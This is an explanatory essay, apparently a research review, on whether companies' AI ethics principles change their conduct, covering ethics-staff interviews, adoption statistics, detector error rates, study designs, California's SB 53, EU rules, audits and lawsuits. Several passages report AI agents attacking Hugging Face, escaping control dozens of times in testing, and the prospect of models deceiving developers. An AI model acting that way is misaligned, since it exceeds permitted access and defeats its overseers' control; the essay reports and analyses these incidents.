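Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with better data produced less biased predictions, and about a third of that improvement came from the extra effort they put in when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, although they may have been better engineers to begin with. Most engineers did not follow the guide, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

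Most participants did the task as a homework assignment, so it may not represent work at a large company. Still, the result is discouraging for a company that circulates its principles and expects engineers to do the rest. Better data helped more than advice, so a principle could still matter if it persuaded executives to pay for better data. The experiment did not test this.

Evidence on training is weaker. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports that group role-play improved participants' scores for noticing ethical issues and reasoning about consequences, but noticing a problem doesn't necessarily stop someone from shipping the product. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026) draws on 70 ethics workshops but acknowledges that nobody formally evaluated the results. Its data does not include the most resistant teams, and the organisers don't know whether participating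 teams carried out the objectives they set.

Developers have also begun writing ethical principles into the instruction files of AI coding agents. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) suggests testing whether these instructions change what the agents do. Such tests should be easier to run than experiments on people, since researchers can give an agent the same task thousands of times, with and without the principle.

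### Ethics staff without authority

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, of which 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Across the studies, awareness of responsible AI had grown and companies had adopted more toolkits and guidelines, but staff often lacked the training and support to use them well.

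In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, to study how ethics work goes wrong from day to day. Colleagues usually welcomed these staff and agreed with their aims, but the staff could rarely require anyone to change a product. They had to persuade people instead, and three features of the companies made this hard.

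Product managers control a team's time and money, and executives expect them to release products quickly. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay its release. One former engineer said that no vice-president wanted to support an ethics team that was holding up somebody's launch.

Companies judge teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at one large company had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, and he never saw evidence strong enough to show this.

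**Reorganisations.** The same intern had three bosses in three months. Each reshuffle can cost ethics staff the personal relationships on which their influence depends.

Whether a team fixed a problem depended heavily on who was in it. Some ethics staff avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. If that works, an ethical concern changes a decision, but an outsider who searches the company's documents for ethical language will miss it.

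A few interviewees described a stronger system, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of each project and a committee had to approve sensitive projects. Most of those who had seen it liked it. But formal procedures can become empty. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that earlier workplace research often found staff treating documentation as a compliance task.

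Ali and colleagues conclude that policies, practices and outcomes did not match at these companies, but they consider "ethics washing" too simple a description, because ethics staff did get some products changed. Their study cannot show how often this happened. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually devoted to the work, and nobody may be free to discuss the worst cases.

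Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but an ethics team can hardly influence the decisions of product managers who don't know it exists.

### Who thinks they are in charge?

Ethics staff tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a concern gets attention. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles. Many managers instead saw themselves as following standards their leaders had set. One said he trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. If engineers leave ethics to product managers, and product managers leave it to executives, a concern can pass through the whole company without anyone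 acting on it.

About 80% of the people surveyed reported at least one responsible practice, but easier practices were more common. For example, 47% had considered and protected data privacy, while 14% had attacked their own systems to look for weaknesses. When asked about obstacles, 77% said it was unclear what "responsibility" looked like.

After adjusting for industry and company size, Smith and colleagues found that people whose companies had responsible AI principles were more likely to report each of the eight practices in the survey than people whose companies did not. The odds were 1.8 to 7.1 times as high, depending on the practice. For companies with a specific policy on generative AI, the odds of attacking their own systems to test them were 14 times as high.

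Smith and colleagues describe this last result as "fourteen times more likely", but odds differ from probabilities. Suppose 20% of people at companies without principles had taken ethics training. Their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 7.1 gives about 1.8, or a probability of 64%. People at companies with principles would then be about three times as likely to have taken the training, not seven times.

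This survey is the closest the workplace research comes to evidence that principles and conduct go together, but it does not show that the principles caused the conduct. The same person reported both the company's principles and their own practices, and someone who cares about the subject is more likely to notice the principles and to adopt the practices. Principles were also most strongly linked to attending training, which is not a decision about a product. Smith and colleagues suggest that companies may introduce principles and training together. Google funded the research, and only about half of the respondents described their role as product manager.

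### When a hollow statement is useful

In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked what had persuaded companies to take responsible AI more seriously, whereas Ali and colleagues asked about obstacles. In 2023 they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies who had seen or influenced how their company set its priorities. All 16 mentioned the fear of bad publicity, and nearly all mentioned legal compliance. Six found it useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, which fits the students' response to the Volkswagen story.

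Two participants said that performative statements can lead to real work. One said, "The performative-ness of it actually does open space for more performance of it." One plausible reason is that staff can quote the company's words back to it, which is how aspirational talk would have to work inside a company. Another participant described tying a proposal to values in a letter from the chief executive, and some of the product managers interviewed by Smith and colleagues said that principles helped them raise concerns other than speed.

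The evidence for this claim is thin, though, because it rests on remarks by two people, and "more performance" could mean more action or more show. Wang, Datta and Dickerson also think performative statements lead to real work only if the public does not reward companies for empty ones or punish them too harshly for sincere efforts that fail. One participant's company was working on responsible AI but kept quiet about it for fear of criticism. Outsiders who treat every shortfall as hypocrisy may therefore lead some companies to hide real work.

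All three interview studies, which covered 66 people in total, found that the pressure to ship products usually outweighs ethical concerns. The participants included product managers, which strengthens the finding because they might have been expected to defend themselves against the complaints of ethics staff. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". But all three studies relied on volunteers and on people recommended by other participants. Large American technology companies also dominate this research. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included participants from Asia.

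Senior executives may give a more positive account. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, surveyed 1,000 large organisations and accepted answers only from top executives who knew about their company's responsible AI strategy. The paper reported "significant strides" as well as gaps in implementation. Executives have reason to count a procedure as working and are less likely than ethics specialists to remember when it failed. Researchers could settle such disagreements by watching people at work, but Deng and colleagues found only three studies that used contextual inquiry, a method based on such observation.

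### What makes an ethics office more than a symbol?

Most outsiders cannot interview a company's staff, but they can ask how it has set up its ethics office. The philosophical paper on ethics offices argues that an office is merely symbolic unless it has power, meaning that it can get other departments to do things they would not otherwise do. It takes three conditions for power from a 1971 theory of organisations:

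- The office deals with an uncertainty that matters to other departments, such as how regulators or users will react to a product.
- The company could not easily replace it.
- Its work is connected to that of other departments, and the company would soon run into trouble without it.

Google's 2019 advisory council arguably failed the last condition, because product teams could have ignored its advice. The paper also lists questions a journalist or auditor could ask a company. The table groups the most important questions by feature and adds reasons for and against relying on each.

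| Feature | What to ask | Why it suggests seriousness | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the office refuse a project, and has it done so? | The company gives up products it wanted to launch | The office may refuse only minor projects |
| Budget | How many staff does it have, compared with the teams it reviews? | An insincere company would rather save the money | The money may go on publicity |
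| Access to design decisions | Does it see projects before teams make the main choices? | Teams can still act on its advice cheaply | Staff may attend meetings where nobody listens |
| Independence | Who can dismiss its members, and may they criticise the company? | Managers cannot easily silence bad news | Outsiders may know too little about the products |

The authority to refuse projects is probably the best single sign that an ethics office changes decisions, because a company that only wants to look responsible is unlikely to give up a valuable project. A record with no refusals is hard to interpret. The office may be powerless, or it may see projects so early that teams fix the problems before anyone has to refuse. Examples of designs that changed after a review would help distinguish these two cases.

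A company can still be ethics-washing even if its ethics office has real power. As the paper points out, the office may be too small for the company, executives may bypass it when a deadline is close, or it may help cover up misconduct.

Requiring that the company would soon run into trouble without its ethics office seems too strict. A team that delays unsafe launches might be doing its job well, and closing it would speed the company up until something went wrong, perhaps years later. The paper responds that an ethics office can become indispensable because of pressure from customers, governments or employees who are hard to replace. But the office's power then shows how strong the pressure is, not necessarily how sincere the company is. Likewise, a company that keeps its promises at great sacrifice may be responding to pressure rather than acting sincerely.

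The paper also argues that a company that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer questions about them, and that failing to answer is a reason to suspect ethics-washing. This is a weak reason if sincere companies also stay silent. Lawyers worried about trade secrets or lawsuits may advise companies to say nothing, whether or not their commitments are sincere.

### What closures and dismissals show

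Critics often cite the closure of ethics and safety teams as proof that a company never meant its principles. The best-known individual case is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it accepted her resignation. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team during company-wide job cuts but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

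OpenAI, which had already disbanded its alignment team in 2024, reorganised its safety work again in the summer of 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Dent (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* that the company had also reportedly disbanded the team that assesses whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

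Closing a team shows that a company's executives thought they could manage without it, which is some evidence that the team lacked power by the end. The team may still have changed decisions earlier, and the company may still hold the principles the team served. After the reported change at OpenAI, the company still tested GPT-6 Astra and strengthened its protections before release, although outsiders cannot tell whether this work was as thorough as before.

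Merging a safety team into a research department could let its staff join projects earlier, as Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted to do. But the staff may also end up reporting to managers whose success depends on releasing models, which would reduce the team's independence.

Ethics teams also close for reasons unrelated to ethics. Suppose ten companies each have one ethics team, and each company closes a tenth of its teams at random to save money. The chance that at least one ethics team closes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To show that a company targeted its ethics staff, a researcher would need to compare cuts to that staff with cuts in other departments.

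Resignations need similar care. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026, warning of risks. People who have watched a company make decisions can provide some of the best evidence, particularly if they name a decision and say what was wrong with it. However, colleagues who are content with how the company handles safety have no reason to say so publicly.

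A dismissal can also affect people who keep their jobs. Many of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru when describing the risks of speaking up, especially for people from marginalised groups. However, seven of the 16 people Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed said that publicity about companies mistreating or closing their responsible AI teams gave other companies a reason to set themselves apart.

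An investigator would need a company's review records from before and after it closed its ethics team to find out what the closure changed. The records would show how many projects the team examined, how many it altered or delayed, and who can now stop a launch. If reviews continue and still change products, the company has moved the work elsewhere. If reviews stop, or every project starts to pass, the principles have lost whatever influence the team gave them.

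## Can these studies show that commitments change conduct?

Researchers have measured how vaguely companies write, how far their claims exceed their records, and how many of their promises they can document. None of these measures shows how a company would have behaved if it had made no promises.

### The missing comparison

A commitment changes a company's conduct only if the company would otherwise have acted differently. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody can see what a company that published AI principles in 2019 would have done without them. Wang and colleagues proposed that companies report on each pledge after about six months, partly to clarify whether they changed their actions "relative to what they may have done absent making such commitments". Such reports would help, but a company has an incentive to credit its pledge with work it had already planned.

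The problem is easier to see in symbols. For each company, let *Y*₁ be its yearly rate of AI incidents if it makes a commitment, and *Y*₀ its rate if it does not. The effect of the commitment is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀. Researchers see only *Y*₁ for companies that made the commitment and only *Y*₀ for the rest, so when they compare the two groups they get

observed difference = effect on the companies that committed + selection effect.

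The selection effect is the difference in *Y*₀ between the groups, or how far apart they would have been if nobody had made a commitment. It can make commitments seem to have an effect when they have none, or hide a real effect, as these invented incident rates show.

| | Adopters, with principles | Adopters, without principles (nobody sees this) | Other companies | What researchers observe | True effect |
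|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles do nothing | 2% | 2% | 4% | Adopters do better by 2 points | None |
| Principles work | 4% | 6% | 4% | No difference | Down 2 points |

To guess which of these is closer to the truth, one has to know what kind of company adopts principles.

### Who adopts AI principles?

Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, made the most thorough attempt to find out. They listed 8,734 firms that held AI patents or had posted at least five AI job advertisements in 2019. Six research assistants searched the web for each firm's principles, accepting only English texts on official websites. They found 125 sets, covering 1.4% of the firms, but most of the listed firms were private companies or startups that did little or no AI research.

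The statistical analysis covers only the 496 firms with full financial data. Among these, firms were more likely to have principles if they advertised more AI jobs requiring a PhD, published more AI research, or worked more with universities. Larger firms were also more likely to have them in most versions of the analysis. The number of AI patents made no detectable difference.

Ahmed and Jia explain this by bargaining power. AI researchers are scarce and many care about responsible AI, so companies competing for them publish principles as part of what they offer. Ahmed and Jia quote Palantir's chief executive, who said some of his favourite employees had left over the company's work for US immigration enforcement.

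They report that each one-unit increase in demand for AI researchers raised the odds of adoption by 22%, but it is unclear what a unit is. They describe the measure as the logarithm of a firm's job advertisements, averaged over three years, and its highest value is 17.1. If that description is right, one firm posted about 27 million advertisements a year for AI researchers with PhDs. More likely, they added up three yearly logarithms, which would put that firm at about 300 advertisements a year. The direction of the result is therefore more informative than the percentage.

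The evidence for bargaining power is suggestive at best. Demand for deep learning specialists, the scarcest researchers, predicted adoption, while demand for other AI researchers did not. But the two estimates are only about one standard error apart if their errors are unrelated, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ahmed and Jia acknowledge another possible explanation, that companies doing a lot of AI research may understand its dangers better. They reply that hiring still predicted adoption when they controlled for published research. But hiring and publishing are so closely correlated that a sample with fewer than 90 adopters can hardly separate their effects.

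These companies differ from the rest before they adopt principles, and for the question of conduct, that matters more than why they adopt them. A company whose researchers could easily leave may take their objections seriously whether or not it has published any principles, which would make principles look effective when they are not. The same company probably builds more powerful systems and has more users, so it has more opportunities to cause harm, which would hide the benefit of principles that do work. Both effects are plausible, and Ahmed and Jia did not measure conduct, so their data cannot show which is stronger.

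The companies' principles hardly differ. Ahmed and Jia ran the texts of 86 listed companies through a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. They found the same themes of privacy, transparency, fairness and bias whether they set the model to five topics or ten. Medical researchers can strengthen a claim about a drug by showing that larger doses have a greater effect. A similar test here would compare companies with stronger and weaker commitments, but the principles are so alike that few such comparisons are possible.

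The adoption dates are also approximate. They come from the first copy of each page saved by archive.org, so a company may have published its principles months earlier. The search took place between November 2022 and May 2023, so a company that had quietly deleted its principles by then would probably count as never having had any.

### A detector that is right 80% of the time

Researchers who set aside the causal question and only try to identify ethics-washing still need to test their method on companies already known to be ethics-washing or not. Wen and Guo had something close to this for AI washing. Six experts, two of them former enforcement officers, reviewed 8,000 cases, and the researchers could check the labels against regulators' findings, although regulators confirm violations only in the cases they investigate. Nobody has a comparable list for ethics-washing, so when researchers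 call a detector "accurate", they usually mean that it agrees with their own definition.

An accurate detector would still wrongly flag many companies. If 20 of 100 companies are ethics-washing and the detector classifies 80% of each group correctly, it would flag 16 companies that are ethics-washing and 16 that are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 companies that are washing | 16 | 4 |
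| 80 companies that are not | 16 | 64 |

The detector flags 32 companies, and half of them are honest, because a fifth of the 80 honest companies is as many as four-fifths of the 20 that are washing. If only 10 of the 100 were washing, it would flag 8 of them and 18 honest companies, so 69% of its flags would be wrong. This second case may be more realistic. Wen and Guo cite estimates that AI washing occurs in about 11% of company-quarters in the United States and 12–15% in China, though nobody knows whether ethics-washing is as common.

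The detector also exaggerates how common washing is, because it flags 32% of companies when the true figure is 20%. A researcher who knew its error rates could correct this:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of washers caught − false alarm rate) = (0.32 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20.

But the error rates can come only from companies whose status is known, which brings back the original problem.

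A second test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If another 80% accurate detector were applied to the 32 flagged companies, it would flag about 13 of the 16 washers and only 3 of the 16 honest companies, so about four in five accusations would be right. Two detectors that read the company's own reports will tend to make the same mistakes. Combining a text score with government inspection records would come closer to having unrelated mistakes.

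### What incident databases count

AI incidents seem to be a more objective measure, but databases of them depend heavily on news reports and on what companies disclose. The number a researcher sees is roughly

reported incidents = users × incidents per user × share of incidents that become public.

The number of publicly reported incidents depends on how many users a company has, how many incidents occur per user, and what share of incidents the company discloses. A commitment is supposed to reduce only the incidents per user. Researchers can allow for the number of users if companies publish it. Disclosure is harder to allow for, because a company that takes its principles seriously may start to disclose more. If its incidents fall from 10 a year to 5 while the share it discloses rises from 20% to 80%, the public count doubles from 2 to 4.

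The break-ins of July 2026 show how much a company's record can depend on what it discloses. OpenAI itself disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A company that had a similar accident and kept quiet would have a clean record. OpenAI later told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. The public had heard of only some of these incidents.

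Audit scores have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues thought it fair to score only published evidence because "companies themselves control their scores", but that control also means that if the average score rose next year, nobody could tell whether conduct or only documentation had improved. Evaluators could keep some criteria secret until they had collected the evidence, but companies would then complain, with some justification, that they had not known what to disclose.

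### One or two companies decide the result

Even with perfect incident data, researchers would have too few companies to tell whether principles reduce incidents. Ahmed and Jia's 125 adopters could be compared with the other 8,600 firms. If 3% of those firms had an incident in a given year and principles made no difference, about four adopters would have one. If principles reduced the rate to 2%, two or three adopters would.

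The standard error of the adopters' rate is

√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 125) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points, and the margin of error is about 3 points either way. (The other group is so large that it adds almost nothing.) A study like this would detect a true reduction of one point only about one time in ten. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need around 2,000 adopters, about 16 times as many as Ahmed and Jia found.

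Even if principles prevented every incident, a study of this size could only just detect the effect, because 125 firms with a 3% risk each would have no incidents about 2% of the time by chance. Critics should therefore not take a finding of "no significant effect" from such a study as proof that principles have no effect, and companies should not take one striking result as proof that they work.

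Following the same firms for several years would add information, but a company with weak controls in 2021 probably still has them in 2022. Five years of data on 125 companies would therefore provide less information than one year of data on 625 companies.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

A better design, difference-in-differences, compares how much companies change. Researchers measure both groups before and after the adopters publish their principles, then calculate

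effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before).

If the adopters' incident rate falls from 6% to 5% while the others' rate rises from 3% to 4%, the estimate is (5 − 6) − (4 − 3) = −2 percentage points. The adopters' final rate is still higher, so comparing only the final rates would make them look worse. Subtracting each group's starting rate removes any constant difference between the companies, such as the kind of product they sell.

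Companies published their principles in different years, mostly from 2018 onwards, and researchers can take advantage of this. For the companies that adopted principles in year *g*, the effect by a later year *t* is

effect(*g*, *t*) = change from *g* − 1 to *t* among these companies − change over the same years among companies that had not adopted by *t*.

Averaging these estimates over all the adoption years prevents one unusual year from determining the result. Companies that adopt later are also a better comparison group than companies that never adopt, because they are more like the early adopters.

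Economists noticed only fairly recently that the usual regression, which adjusts for each company's average and each year's average, can mislead because it also uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones. If principles reduce a company's incidents by one more point each year after adoption, then in 2021 a company that has just adopted them improves by a point, but so does one that adopted them in 2018. Comparing the two gives an estimated effect of zero. The formula above avoids this by leaving companies that have already adopted principles out of the comparison group.

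The design also rests on assumptions that AI companies could easily violate.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Without principles, both groups' incident rates would have changed by the same amount | Adopters' products may gain users faster, for example after the release of ChatGPT |
| Companies do not change before the recorded date | Google gave up Project Maven days before it published its principles |
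| One company's principles do not affect another's conduct | Staff change jobs, and rivals copy each other's practices |
| The share of incidents that become public stays the same | Adopters disclose more, or journalists start to watch them more closely |

A company that publishes principles because of a scandal violates the first assumption in a way that can make the principles look more effective than they are. If it normally has three incidents a year, has seven in one year, publishes its principles and then returns to three, the calculation counts the drop of four as an effect of the principles. Researchers can check for this problem by plotting incidents for several years before adoption. If the adopters' incidents were already diverging from other companies', the estimate is suspect, though similar trends before adoption don't guarantee similar trends afterwards.

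The design also doesn't make up for the small number of adopters. A change is the difference between two noisy rates, so if a company's incidents in one year don't predict its incidents in the next, the standard error rises from 1.5 points to about 2.2. Researchers would do better to measure something more frequent than newsworthy accidents. They could record whether a company released each new model with its safety results, or how many days it took to fix a reported flaw.

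Companies could run a stronger test themselves. A firm with 200 product teams could introduce a mandatory ethics review in 100 of them, chosen at random, and in the rest a year later. Because the two groups would otherwise differ only by chance, comparing them during that year would show whether the review works, but not whether the company's public promise led it to introduce the review.

### What happened when governments required disclosure

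Environmental researchers could use this design because governments changed the rules on known dates. From 2013, the United Kingdom required listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and colleagues compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe and found that the affected companies reduced their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. The EU's carbon market already collected verified emissions data from individual plants, so the researchers did not have to rely on what the companies wrote about themselves.

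This is encouraging evidence that compulsory disclosure can change conduct. It is less direct evidence about greenwashing, since a company can pollute less and still exaggerate. The effect may also depend heavily on what the law requires companies to disclose. Investors and campaigners can rank companies by their carbon emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same for every company, but the new laws on AI mostly require companies to publish rules they have written for themselves.

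### California's law on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish and comply with a safety framework. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

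The most useful provision for detecting ethics-washing is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. An insincere company can still write a vague framework, but it takes a legal risk if it claims to follow rules it ignores. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so the state would need to find out what the company knew.

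The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The same analysis lists other late changes that affect what evidence is available. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made companies' assessments of internally used models confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported critics' concern that the changes had weakened safeguards for people inside the companies.

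The July break-ins showed how narrow the reporting duty is. State officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic" risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Deceiving the developer can count without any harm, but only if it materially increases such a risk. Constantin reported that in August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing.

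When companies do report an incident, outsiders will learn little about it. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's yearly summaries, due from January 2027, must anonymize and aggregate them. A researcher could see that incidents had become rarer across the industry, but could not connect individual incidents to the companies that had promised to prevent them.

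In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach, arguing that companies have most of the expertise, that premature rules could lock in bad policy, and that a law like SB 53 produces evidence for writing better laws. They also want California to strengthen its system for checking what companies claim. Several contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

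Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send regulators a safety framework and reports on their riskiest models. They agree to publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The penalties in the AI Act, the law behind the code, are much larger than California's. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, including for giving regulators misleading information, and the European Commission's power to impose them on these developers was due to begin in August 2026. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Fines of this size make it risky to mislead a European regulator, but outside researchers cannot check most of what the regulator receives.

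Both systems also make companies' past promises harder to interpret. A company that must comply with whatever it publishes has a reason to promise less. If frameworks become shorter and vaguer under these laws, companies may be becoming less ambitious, or they may now expect someone to hold them to the text.

### Outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors for their safety work by 31 December 2026. They also face January deadlines for setting standards for their internal controls and for reviews by their boards, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadlines implement a non-binding agreement with the Trump administration, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). This is another voluntary commitment, but anyone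 can check on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor.

How much the auditors add to the evidence will depend on details that were unsettled in early December. The companies are to hire them before the deadline for the standards, so the first auditors may begin without an agreed definition of what counts as passing. Who chooses and pays them also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required polluting factories to hire their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study of 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

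Auditing AI takes more judgement than measuring emissions from a chimney, but an auditor who wants the contract renewed has the same reason to be lenient. Rubio-Licht reported that a bill in the US House of Representatives, which OpenAI supports, would go further than the voluntary agreement and require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their work.

Honest audits would show whether companies do what they say, which would be a large improvement on scoring their websites. But audits alone would not show that the commitments caused the companies' conduct. All six companies have the same deadline, so researchers won't be able to compare them with similar companies that start later. An auditor could partly address this by checking old records to see whether a company was already running a test before it promised to.

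### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Regulators and courts can demand documents that companies would not publish. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September 2026 (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company in November. Its complaint comes close to a formal charge of ethics-washing. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

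OpenAI will have a chance to answer these allegations. A subpoena also does not guarantee evidence. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Florida had sued the company over ChatGPT in June, alleging that it concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

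Companies also become more careful about what they claim when investors can sue them. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several non-profits brought against five AI developers, quotes the document Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the insurance industry could cover. American law lets investors sue over false statements in such a document, so researchers could compare it with the company's blog posts and look for assurances that appear only in the posts, where they carry less legal risk.

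Lawsuits produce a skewed sample because regulators investigate companies they already suspect, so internal documents from ten lawsuits could not show how common ethics-washing is. Detectors lack examples of companies whose conduct is known in detail, and the documents could supply a few. However, many cases will end in settlements that leave the facts in dispute and the documents sealed.

Internal documents can also help with the missing comparison in a way that statistics on 125 companies cannot. An investigator could look for a decision that changed after somebody invoked the commitment. A launch plan with a date, an engineer's objection that the safety framework requires another test, and a revised plan with a later date would be good evidence that the commitment changed what the company did. The investigator would still have to ask whether the engineer would have objected without a framework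 to cite. Messages about how to reword the framework so that the launch can go ahead would instead show that the company put the launch ahead of the commitment.
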